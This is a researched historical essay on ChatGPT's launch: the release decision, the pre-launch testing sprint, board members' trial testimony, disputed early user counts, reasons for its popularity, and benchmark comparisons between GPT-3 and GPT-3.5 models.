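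Accounts conflict more sharply over whether the release was part of a plan. Kahn paraphrases Brockman as saying that it was done "almost as a Hail Mary", a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game, and Brockman admitted that he had doubted it would work. Fraser Kelton, OpenAI's former head of product, was less willing to attribute it to luck. When his co-host Nabeel Hyatt used the phrase "happy accident" on the podcast Hallway Chat a year after the launch, Kelton answered "no, no, no". Schulman and Altman evidently had their own reasons for wanting a release, so the launch was more deliberate than "Hail Mary" suggests, but no one involved claims to have foreseen its success.

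The accounts agree, or are at least consistent, on several points. OpenAI had a better model and chose not to wait for it. It had considered narrower tools before settling on a general chatbot. It made the decision in the second half of November and launched within about two weeks. One purpose was to learn from the public, though the executives may have had other motives. None of the accounts describes OpenAI preparing for ChatGPT to become its most important product.

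### The two-week sprint

The team cancelled its plans for Thanksgiving, 24 November, and got to work. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed. According to the New York Times report relayed by Business Insider, OpenAI reused a chat interface that it had made for a demonstration to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates earlier in 2022.

The team had not yet tested the system for security vulnerabilities, so it spent much of the sprint on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Jan Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" and that outside groups did the same. A separate early-access programme collected feedback from trusted users. Sandhini Agarwal said the testers found unwanted outputs, but only kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced.

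Comparison with models already in use was central to the decision. Agarwal said that the team did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available and OpenAI considered it safe enough. Schulman said that his team's biggest concern was that the model made things up, but that "you can't wait until your system is perfect to release it". Because InstructGPT and other language models were already in use, the team decided that ChatGPT would be ready for release if it did better than those models on factuality and safety. Before the launch, "limited evaluations" suggested that it was "a bit more factual and safe" than other models, and OpenAI released it.

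A test of this kind compares the quality of answers but not how many people will receive them. Suppose an older model gives a harmful or badly wrong answer in 4 of every 100 conversations, and a new one in 3 of every 100. The new model passes, but if people have ten times as many conversations with it, it produces seven and a half times as many bad answers. The people receiving them may also differ. Developers who used the API had some idea of what a language model was, and OpenAI reviewed their applications before launch, whereas anyone who signed up could use ChatGPT.

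The team's forecasts therefore affected its view of safety. Agarwal said the risk had felt fine "as a research preview", which was how OpenAI first intended the system. A modest improvement on existing models was a defensible standard for an experiment with tens of thousands of curious users, but a much weaker one for a product that soon had millions. Leike argued that testers cannot foresee everything, so OpenAI had to watch how people used a system and respond. He also said the team had known before the release that jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get around a model's refusals, was possible.

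OpenAI was apparently still deciding whether to launch on the last night. Mark Chen, later the company's chief research officer, recalled "a real decision the night before." Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had looked at ten of the model's answers and found only about half of them acceptable, according to *Inside ChatGPT, AI Assistants, and Building at OpenAI*, a written summary of a podcast with Chen and Turley. Ten answers are too few to measure a model's quality, but the episode shows that one of OpenAI's most senior researchers was unsure about the system hours before its release. Chen's account also complicates the claim that Schulman made the final decision two weeks earlier.

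The name changed that night too. The working title, "Chat with GPT-3.5", meant nothing to people who didn't already follow OpenAI's models. In the *Nick Turley* episode of Lenny's Podcast, Turley says the team had settled for it because "we really didn't think it was going to be a successful product". He described the change to "ChatGPT" as a split-second decision, and later thought that plain "Chat" might have been better. OpenAI bought chat.com in mid-2023 for more than $10 million in cash and stock.

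### What insiders expected

Before the launch, OpenAI employees guessed on Slack how many users ChatGPT would attract. The Verge reports that most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and that when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. In a November 2023 Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023), an employee described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two reports may concern different polls, or the person who suggested a million may not have placed a bet. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, at least 20 times what most employees had guessed in The Verge's account.

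The day before the launch, Brockman told staff he expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report covered by Business Insider. A year later he wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. *The race to dominate A.I* (Weise and Metz, 2023) also found that OpenAI's researchers and engineers had been focused on more advanced technology, and that neither Altman nor the company appreciated what they were about to release.

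OpenAI's actions before the launch support its staff's accounts of being surprised by ChatGPT's success, though people may exaggerate such surprise because it makes a better story. The company kept an awkward working title until the last night and launched just before a holiday period. Turley said that he would certainly not have chosen that week if he had known how big the launch would be. He had planned to release the chatbot and come back after the holidays to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. *ChatGPT's Next Act*, another summary of an interview with him, describes the release as a free demo that OpenAI planned to run for one month.

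Some people at the company expected more than others. Schulman told Heaven that he had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but not to become mainstream. The private beta gave Fedus some confidence, but he thought any general-purpose chatbot was unlikely to succeed. On launch day Altman tweeted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", but called ChatGPT itself "very much a research release". In January 2023 he said that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". A tenth of the actual number of users in the first five days would have been about 100,000, the highest guess in the betting pool.

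The team was also nervous about the reception. Kim recalled that they expected either total indifference or active contempt. OpenAI told staff not to treat the release as a product launch, according to The Atlantic's 2025 article. The magazine had reported two years earlier that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the release had happened. The company's internal description, "low-key research preview", later became a joke that employees printed on laptop stickers.

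### What the board knew

Two former members of OpenAI's board said that the board also did not know about the decision. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its role included overseeing such decisions. The evidence emerged in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who argued that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

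On 6 May the court played a video deposition by Toner, who had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the board soon afterwards. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". The experience contributed to her belief that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) also reports that the directors learned of the launch from social media, not from the company's leaders.

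Business Insider's report of the same deposition differs on how Toner first learned of the release, though Altman did not tell her in either version. As quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner said she first became aware of it when an employee asked another board member whether the board knew about it. She may have seen the screenshots around the same time.

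Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that something so large had happened "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* links her remarks to the period before the release, but Robertson and colleagues report that she was complaining about the lack of advance notice, a complaint the directors could have made only once they knew of the launch.

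Zilis presumably meant the other directors when she said "the entire board", because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and knew about the launch. Her testimony needs more caution than Toner's. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, she works for his company Neuralink, and she is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from her earlier deposition. Toner also had a history of conflict with Altman. Still, the two women agree on the central fact, and neither had an obvious reason to invent it, since other directors could have contradicted them.

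Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove Altman, testified too. CBS News reports that she and Toner spoke about the decision to fire him.

If OpenAI's leaders expected a month-long demo with fewer than 50,000 users, they may not have told the board simply because they thought the release too minor to mention. Toner saw not telling the board as one example of a wider pattern in Altman's dealings with it. Whatever the forecast, OpenAI was about to let the public use a chatbot that its own staff had tried to break and that its chief scientist doubted, and some employees thought the company was rushing. A board responsible for the safety of the technology could reasonably have wanted to know that beforehand, even if only a few thousand people were going to use the chatbot.

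When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that", Altman answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk had brought the case mainly to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

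## The first months of ChatGPT and the part played by free access

OpenAI put almost no effort into announcing ChatGPT. On 30 November 2022 the company published a blog post, and Altman tweeted, "today we launched ChatGPT. try talking with it here". His link led to a page where people could open an account and start typing.

### Launch week

At first the release seemed as minor as most of the staff had expected. Fedus told The Verge that the team held a launch meeting in a small room and nothing dramatic followed. A few hours after the site opened, while the researchers slept, users in Japan overloaded the servers and it crashed. By the next day the team had realised that "this is big". Kim remembered the monitoring dashboards as "just always red", and users often saw a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. The launch coincided with NeurIPS, the main annual conference for AI research, where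 ChatGPT soon became the main topic of conversation.

Kahn collected some uses of ChatGPT from its first 24 hours. A software executive had it debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, and an engineer asked for a *Seinfeld* script. A Stanford dermatologist asked it medical questions. A marketer had it write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and many students gave it their homework. AIwire (2022) reported that ChatGPT's songs and poems had set the internet "abuzz". Schulman, who was checking Twitter constantly, told Heaven of a "crazy period" when his feed filled with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers.

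*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and outside academics, reports that ChatGPT had more than a million registered users by 5 December. Kahn points out that Facebook took ten months to reach a million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Facebook, which in 2004 admitted only students at certain universities. Registration is also a weak sign of use, since the million includes everyone who opened an account, asked one question and never came back.

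A few days after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users, Brockman tweeted that it had reached two million. According to Roose's New York Times article, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth. Over the following months, outsiders had to estimate the number of users.

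### One hundred million users or thirty million

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS produced the most famous estimate, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after launch. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. In the same week, Roose reported a much lower figure of more than 30 million users, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers.

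Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, and Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* give more detail from UBS. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* (2023) has figures from Similarweb, the web-traffic company whose data UBS used. The numbers count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
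|---|---|---|---|
| 57 million | Monthly active users, as UBS estimated them | First month | Engadget |
| 123 million | Unique visitors in a month, as UBS estimated them | January 2023 | Wodecki |
| About 13 million | Unique visitors in a day | Late January 2023 | Wodecki |
| 304 million | Visits to the whole OpenAI.com site | December 2022 | Synthedia |
| 667 million | Visits to the whole OpenAI.com site | January 2023 | Synthedia |
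| Over 30 million | "Users", with no definition | Two months after launch | Khaleej Times |
| About 5 million | Visits in a day | Two months after launch | Khaleej Times |

The UBS figures are consistent with one another, since the bank reported month-on-month growth of 116% and 57 million times 2.16 is 123 million. But a count of unique visitors can exceed the number of users. ChatGPT required an account in early 2023, so people who left at the sign-up page or kept getting the capacity notice were visitors but never became users. Someone who visited on both a phone and a laptop could also be counted twice.

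These differences might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the two sets of figures also disagree about visits. Synthedia's 667 million visits in January average about 21.5 million a day, more than four times the 5 million that Roose's sources gave. OpenAI's other pages can't account for the extra visits, since the entire site had only 18 million in November. Some visitors only wanted to read about ChatGPT. Search engines brought just under 30% of January's visits, and 73% of those landed on the launch post. Even if none of these people went on to the chatbot, about 17 million visits a day remain.

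Either Similarweb's estimates were too high or the insiders' numbers were too low, perhaps because they were several weeks old. UBS thought daily visitors had more than doubled between the end of December and the end of January, so a count from early January would have been far too low by February. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered 30 million much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect. Such a sample can mislead if the people who install the extensions browse differently from everyone else, and a sudden surge of new users is hard to estimate from it. But Roose's sources were anonymous, and he did not report what they meant by a user.

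In May 2023 the Pew Research Center reported that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *History Of ChatGPT*. That is about 36 million people in one country, so ChatGPT's audience had passed 30 million by the spring. Pew asked whether people had ever tried ChatGPT, not whether they used it every month, so the survey is only a rough check on monthly use.

ChatGPT had tens of millions of users in January 2023 and may have had 100 million. News coverage often left out this uncertainty. Time's *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram* reported that ChatGPT "crossed 100 million monthly active users in January". MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributed the number to "some estimates" but didn't say it was monthly. Wodecki's article also repeats a Similarweb figure of 266 million "total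 users" since launch. That can't be right if the UBS estimates are even roughly correct, because their monthly figures of 57 million and 123 million add up to only 180 million, even with people who came in both months counted twice. The 266 million were more likely visits.

UBS called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to data from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, cited in a Reuters story republished by Lincoln Daily News. These figures compare estimated visitors to a website with users of apps that people had to install. With the lower estimate, the record is less certain but the growth is still remarkable, since Instagram, as Roose noted, took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

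OpenAI later counted weekly ChatGPT users: 100 million in November 2023 (Gergely 2023, *Inside OpenAI*), 700 million by the end of July 2025 (Chatterji and colleagues) and more than 1.2 billion in October 2026 (Search Engine Journal's timeline). Growth was not steady, and at least some of the early rush was curiosity. Similarweb reported the first fall in traffic in July 2023. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up in the first months sent somewhat fewer messages over the course of 2023, then more from late 2024.

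### What the builders thought had happened

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn in January, "This was definitely surprising." Leike was franker two months later, telling Heaven that he wanted to know what was driving the spread, but "honestly, we don't understand. We don't know." His admission is more believable because, as head of alignment research, he had an obvious interest in crediting human feedback.

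The people who built ChatGPT were puzzled by its reception because so little of it was new. Leike said that the same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year, though the first GPT-3.5 models had reached customers only about eight months before the launch. Schulman said that scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much between the models and that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". The public was seeing two or three years of progress at once, and Agarwal thought that the staff had grown used to language models by working with them every day: "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes".

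As millions of people used ChatGPT for the first time in the weeks after its release, Altman tried to lower expectations. He called it "incredibly limited" on Twitter and warned that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Two people familiar with his views told Roose that he feared a regulatory backlash and disappointment with later models. At an investors' event in January, Altman described such systems as "impressive but not robust". He said the first demonstration looks incredible, but the weaknesses are plain after a hundred.

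People shared screenshots of ChatGPT's failures as well as its successes. Agarwal's team went through the worst examples people had found, many of them jailbreaks, and added them to its training and testing data. The researchers also had one chatbot attack another, then trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. According to Gergely's timeline, OpenAI released performance updates and a conversation history in December, then a button to stop an answer and improvements to factuality in January. Some early updates also dealt with overlong answers, according to The Verge. The users UBS tried to count in January therefore had a slightly better chatbot than the one OpenAI had launched.

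### No charge

Several possible reasons for ChatGPT's popularity don't depend on a new training method, and the simplest is that it was free. OpenAI promised free use only "during the research preview". Its launch post presented the "accessible interface" as a way to gather feedback, and OpenAI offered up to $500 in API credits for the best reports.

ChatGPT was expensive to run, and The Verge found Reddit users who were shocked that it was free. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. At five cents a chat and 5 million chats a day, OpenAI would have spent $250,000 a day. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million. Few companies could have given such a service away for long, but OpenAI was about to receive up to $10 billion from Microsoft.

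OpenAI introduced a paid subscription at the beginning of February 2023. For $20 a month, subscribers got faster answers, priority access to new features, and access at busy times, when many free users could not get in. Because the free version remained, the subscription doesn't show what would have happened without free access. It does show that free access was not always available in the first months. ChatGPT had no waiting list, but users who were turned away saw a page saying it was at capacity, and people kept trying to get in.

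### No prompt-writing

Instruction-following models had already made prompts easier for customers to write, but customers still had no convenient way to hold a conversation with them. In the Playground, the model's text appeared in the same box as the user's, next to settings such as randomness and length, and a customer who wanted a chat had to write it out as a script.

Each time a user sent a message, ChatGPT's software automatically gave the model the earlier turns as well, so the user could write "make it shorter" or "what about in winter?" without repeating the context. Schulman told Heaven that users could "get to what they want by going back and forth". They no longer had to write a good prompt at the first attempt, because they could fix a poor one in the next message.

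The window also looked like the messaging programs people already used, and it worked on a phone, where a page of sliders and unfinished text would have been awkward. According to Synthedia, the share of visits to OpenAI's site from mobile devices rose from 48% in November to 65% in January, though OpenAI didn't release an app until May 2023. The shift to mobile suggests that the new visitors were a different group from the developers who had come before, but it doesn't show whether the window or the publicity attracted them.

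### Answers that people could show to others

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had not built a way to share conversations (Gergely's timeline dates shared links to May 2023), but users could share a screenshot, which showed a request in ordinary words and the answer to it. Readers could understand it without knowing what a language model was. GPT-3's output had been harder to show off this way because readers had to work out where the prompt ended.

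The screenshots may also have given people ideas for what to try, which the private testers, by Brockman's account, had lacked. After the launch, anyone on Twitter could see a cookie recipe, a debugged program or a *Seinfeld* scene, then try something similar. This would explain why the same kind of product captivated the public after leaving most of the 50 friends and relatives unmoved.

Another possibility is that the public was no keener than the testers. About a tenth of the testers had used the chatbot daily. By UBS's estimates, about 13 million of January's 123 million visitors came on a given day, which is also roughly a tenth. The comparison is loose, because the 13 million could be different people each day and there were only 50 testers. But the same modest rate of interest would look far more impressive among a hundred million people than among 50, where it amounts to five people.

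Evidence about who did the sharing comes mostly from Reddit. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examines posts by 89,346 people in the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The median user posted once, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. The discussion in this forum therefore came from many occasional posters rather than a small group of enthusiasts. The study covers posts of every kind over three years, including complaints, so it is only indirect evidence about screenshots in December 2022.

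Traffic figures are also consistent with ChatGPT spreading by word of mouth. According to Synthedia, about 65% of visits to OpenAI's site in January were direct, meaning that people typed the address or used a bookmark. Wodecki reports that display advertising brought in the fewest visits. However, people post the answers that impress or amuse them, so those who first saw ChatGPT through screenshots saw better answers than it usually gave.

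### What else the public could try

If free access or a chat window were enough by itself, earlier products that offered either one should have done well. The closest comparison is OpenAI's Playground, which also gave access to GPT-3.5 models. It required an OpenAI account, but so did ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI invites everyone to test new AI-powered chatbot* (l33tdawg, 2022). The 2020 waiting list can't explain why ChatGPT did better either, since OpenAI had dropped it in November 2021.

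The Playground cost money once a new customer had used up a small free credit. In autumn 2022, OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens for its largest GPT-3.5 models, counting what the customer sent and what the model wrote. A question and answer totalling 300 tokens cost 0.6 cents. A conversation cost more because each new message had to include the earlier turns. Ten such exchanges would add up to 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 16,500 tokens, and cost 33 cents. These sums were small, and having to enter card details for a developers' tool may have deterred curious people more than the price did.

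A capable model that followed instructions did not become a public sensation when OpenAI offered it to developers through the Playground. This comparison can't establish which change mattered, because ChatGPT was free, had a chat window, was trained on dialogue data and was openly offered to the general public. The model closest to ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, had also been available for only a few days when ChatGPT launched, too short a time to tell whether it would have spread on its own.

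Meta's BlenderBot 3 is the best test of the idea that people would flock to any free chatbot. Meta put it online in August 2022 as a free chat page that could search the web. According to Roose, it "had flopped", and its failure was among the reasons some OpenAI employees doubted ChatGPT. Free access and a chat window were therefore not enough to attract a large audience. But BlenderBot 3 also used a different base model from ChatGPT, was trained chiefly for open-ended conversation, and was available only in the United States. The last restriction was serious, because the United States supplied only about 12% of the search traffic to OpenAI's site after ChatGPT's launch, and Japanese users were the first to crash the servers. Meta's Galactica is an even weaker test because it was online for only three days.

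Character.AI had a strong team, including co-founder Daniel De Freitas, the second-named author of Google's LaMDA paper, and had offered a free public chatbot since September 2022. Users chose or invented characters, such as historical figures or fictional heroes, and the page carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. The site attracted a following, which shows that people would happily talk to a language model even when they didn't need an assistant. It did not become a general tool for work and homework that autumn, and its design discouraged such use. Comparing it with ChatGPT therefore does not separate the effect of model quality from the effect of the purpose for which each company offered its model.

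Google had developed LaMDA but kept it from general use. From August 2022 it let small groups of Americans try restricted demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen, including one that would talk only about dogs. Anthropic held Claude back entirely. These models therefore can't show how the public would have received them, but their absence left people who wanted a general-purpose assistant in December 2022 with hardly any alternative to ChatGPT. All the growth that UBS described took place before Microsoft began to offer a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023. Claude opened on 14 March and Google's Bard a week later, according to Search Engine Journal.

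ChatGPT stayed far ahead of its rivals even after they had chat windows and free versions too. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate from April 2025 that it received more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Its early lead, its famous name and users' habits probably explain much of this, although OpenAI had also improved its models many times by then.

### What people came to do

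Knowing what the first users wanted would help decide between these explanations. If most came for company or games, the friendly chat window might have been the main attraction. If they wanted help with writing or code, the model had to be good enough to provide it.

The largest study of what people use ChatGPT for doesn't cover the topics of their messages in the first months. The messages that Chatterji and colleagues sorted by topic start on 15 May 2024, about a year and a half after the release, when the free version already had much better models. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes an analysis of how use has changed since the launch, which is true of the number of messages but not of their topics. The researchers took about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model assign one message from each to a category. They left out users who gave their age as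 under 18, a rule that would have excluded many of the students who did their homework with ChatGPT in its first week.

The earliest topic shares in "How People Use ChatGPT" are from July 2024. Writing made up 36% of messages, practical guidance 29%, requests for information 14%, and technical help, including programming, 12%. By July 2025 writing had fallen to 24% and technical help to around 5%, so the mix can change a lot in a year. Over the whole period, about two-thirds of the writing messages were requests to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text the user supplied. Messages about relationships and personal reflection were 1.9% of the total, and games and role play 0.4%.

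By 2024, then, most people used ChatGPT as the functional assistant that Schulman had wanted, and few used it as they might have used Character.AI. Judging by Kahn's examples, the same was probably true at the beginning, though people ask for more jokes and poems when a chatbot is new to them than when it has become routine. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine first names, compared with 48% by June 2025.

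Editing a letter or explaining a sum also requires a more capable model than small talk does. These uses suggest that the chat window wasn't the only attraction, because people would have had little reason to return to a free page if the model didn't follow their requests. They don't show how good the model had to be, or which part of its training made it good enough.

### Why no single cause stands out

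Every other product the public could try in 2022 differed from ChatGPT in several ways at once. There were only a handful of these products, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the model, the price and the chat window.

The causes also multiply one another's effects. Suppose that each person who likes an answer shows it to 20 others, half of them try the chatbot because it is free, and one in five of those gets an answer worth sharing. Each sharer then produces 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 more, and after ten rounds 1,000 sharers have become about a million. If a charge cuts the proportion who try it from a half to a tenth, each sharer produces only 0.4 more and the spread dies out. A worse model has the same effect if it gives only one person in 25 an answer worth sharing, since 20 × 0.5 × 0.04 is also 0.4.

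In this invented example, removing either free access or the better model prevents nearly all the growth, so the credit can't sensibly be divided into percentages that add up to 100. The real process was more complicated, but this is true to some extent of anything that spreads from person to person. A fairly small improvement in the model, the price or the window could therefore have turned a product that faded into one that spread.

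An experiment could at least have measured the effect of each change from the same starting point, by offering one model to randomly chosen groups with and without a charge, or in the Playground and in a chat window. Gergely's interview with Evan Morikawa, who managed about half of OpenAI's product engineers, describes researchers running A/B experiments on ChatGPT, giving different users different versions. But ChatGPT was an established product by then, so it was too late to run an experiment on people who had never heard of it.

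## What human feedback added and what scale added

ChatGPT's builders believed that OpenAI had changed the model's behavior much more than its capabilities. Schulman told Heaven in March 2023 that benchmark scores hardly differed between the models, but that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent". Leike said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". He said OpenAI had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", meaning that it talked in dialogue, was easy to reach through a chat window and tried to be helpful.

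Leike's list mixes training with product design, since a chat window makes a model easier to use without changing its parameters. More importantly, both men were comparing ChatGPT with models that OpenAI had already built on GPT-3.5. Fedus told Heaven that ChatGPT came "from the same language model as InstructGPT", using that name loosely for the GPT-3.5 instruction models. Since ChatGPT and those earlier models shared a base model, the base model can't explain the differences between them. Both statements could therefore be true even if GPT-3.5 contributed a great deal to ChatGPT's usefulness.

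### Sorting the models

A table with two rows and two columns helps to separate the effects:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci | text-davinci-001 (supervised examples); the InstructGPT of the 2022 paper (supervised examples, then PPO) |
| GPT-3.5 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 (supervised examples); text-davinci-003 (PPO); ChatGPT (PPO and dialogue data) |

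Here davinci is the API's name for the largest GPT-3. Comparing two models in the same row shows what fine-tuning added to one base model. The difference between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 shows roughly what the newer base added. The difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shows roughly what reinforcement learning added, although the training data may have differed too. ChatGPT differs from text-davinci-003 mainly in dialogue data. Schulman and Leike were talking about the bottom right cell. Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and then ChatGPT in December 2022 moved from the top left cell to the bottom right, and would have noticed all the changes at once.

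The table does not include a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3, and OpenAI never published results for one. Comparing ChatGPT with a GPT-3 model trained on the same conversations and rankings would have shown directly how much the newer base model mattered.

"Scale" also only roughly describes the difference between the rows. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-3.5's parameter count. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) joins the two series with a dashed line in its family tree of the models because OpenAI's documentation did not explain how their training differed. The newer base model's improvement may have come as much from its training data, which included a large amount of computer code, as from its size.

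### Why people preferred a model a hundredth of the size

The result most often cited in favour of human feedback is that contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The moon-landing request shows how this can happen. The large model may know far more about the Apollo programme, but if it responds with a list of similar requests, the reader learns none of it, and two simple sentences from a much smaller model are better. Ouyang and colleagues write that contractors still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 was given opening text to make it follow instructions, so the large model's failure to attempt the task was not the whole explanation. Their figure for that comparison, a 71% preference for InstructGPT, is for two models of equal size.

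The test measured preference on everyday requests. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, while questions that called for general knowledge made up only 12.4%. The researchers generally, and sensibly, told contractors to skip items they could only guess at because they lacked the expertise, but this removed some of the prompts on which a larger model's knowledge would have mattered most. Fine-tuning had included very little code, and the small model had not improved on TruthfulQA.

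We can therefore infer little from the comparison about how well a 1.3-billion-parameter version of ChatGPT would have served the software executive who asked the chatbot to debug his code, or students who gave it their homework. An answer that attempted the task but got it wrong would not have been much use to them.

### Scores on standard tests

Ye and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, tested six models from the table on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks. They gave each model its instructions alone, with one worked example and with three. For each dataset they wrote or collected several prompts and kept the three that worked best. The last model was gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI offered on its API from March 2023. It is close but not identical to the ChatGPT of November 2022.

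The original GPT-3, davinci, still depended on the form of the prompt. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, it stopped giving usable answers on most of the datasets they tried. It could not label names and parts of speech from instructions alone, but it could when given three examples.

These are some of the scores for the other five models, first without examples and then with three:

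| Model | Questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | Finding names in a text (CoNLL 2003) | Opinions in laptop reviews (SemEval 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 73.4 / 85.4 | 18.9 / 35.7 | 85.2 / 83.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 83.6 / 86.6 | 69.0 / 54.5 | 92.9 / 97.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 / 82.7 | 54.7 / 61.6 | 86.4 / 85.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 50.5 / 57.7 | 83.8 / 85.9 |
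| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.3 / 80.7 | 43.4 / 57.7 | 85.6 / 90.8 |

The newer base made a large difference on some tasks and hardly any on others. With the same kind of fine-tuning, the score for finding names almost tripled between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, while the score for judging opinions rose by about one point. Fine-tuning did not generally raise the newer base's scores, and code-davinci-002 beat text-davinci-002, the model OpenAI fine-tuned from it, in five of the six comparisons here. Across the full study, Ye and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning helped models decide whether two sentences mean the same thing and work out what a pronoun refers to, but otherwise left performance about the same or worse. They attributed the losses to the alignment tax.

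Ye and colleagues judged text-davinci-003, which added PPO, comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. They concluded that RLHF made a model's responses more human-like without directly improving its performance. The chat model was about as good as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three. They suggested that OpenAI might have used a smaller model for it, but their only evidence was the scores and the lower price.

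The chat model's low score on passages is partly an artefact of SQuAD's scoring, which rewards word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "1911" and the model replies "It opened in 1911", the reply contains the whole reference, but only one of its four words matches. The usual score combines these two proportions, giving 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 40%, for an entirely correct answer. Training had taught the model to reply conversationally, which lowered its score. When three worked examples showed it that a short phrase was enough, its score rose from 55.3 to 80.7.

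There are other reasons not to rely too much on the ranking. Ye and colleagues tested the two base models on only 100 items per dataset, so a score of 93% could easily be five points too high or too low. Changing only the prompt could move some scores by ten points or more. Using the best prompts for each dataset showed the base model at its best, but a member of the public would have just typed a question. None of the tasks involved writing, giving advice or holding a conversation. Within these limits, the study supports Schulman's statement about benchmarks and shows that those benchmarks had little to do with what people liked about ChatGPT.

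### GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published in the month that Schulman made his claim, provides a cleaner comparison of the same base model before and after fine-tuning with human feedback. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams came mainly from its original training.

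By contrast, GPT-4 performed much better than GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, in the bottom tenth of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, in the top tenth. On simple Python programming tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method, so the reason for its higher scores is unclear.

Fine-tuning made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA's misleading questions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after human feedback. (OpenAI notes that it did not check whether the fine-tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.) A model trained on both a proverb and its refutation may need further training to favor the refutation. But fine-tuning also made the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers much less reliable. Before fine-tuning, when the model gave an option an 80% probability,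 that option was right about 80% of the time.

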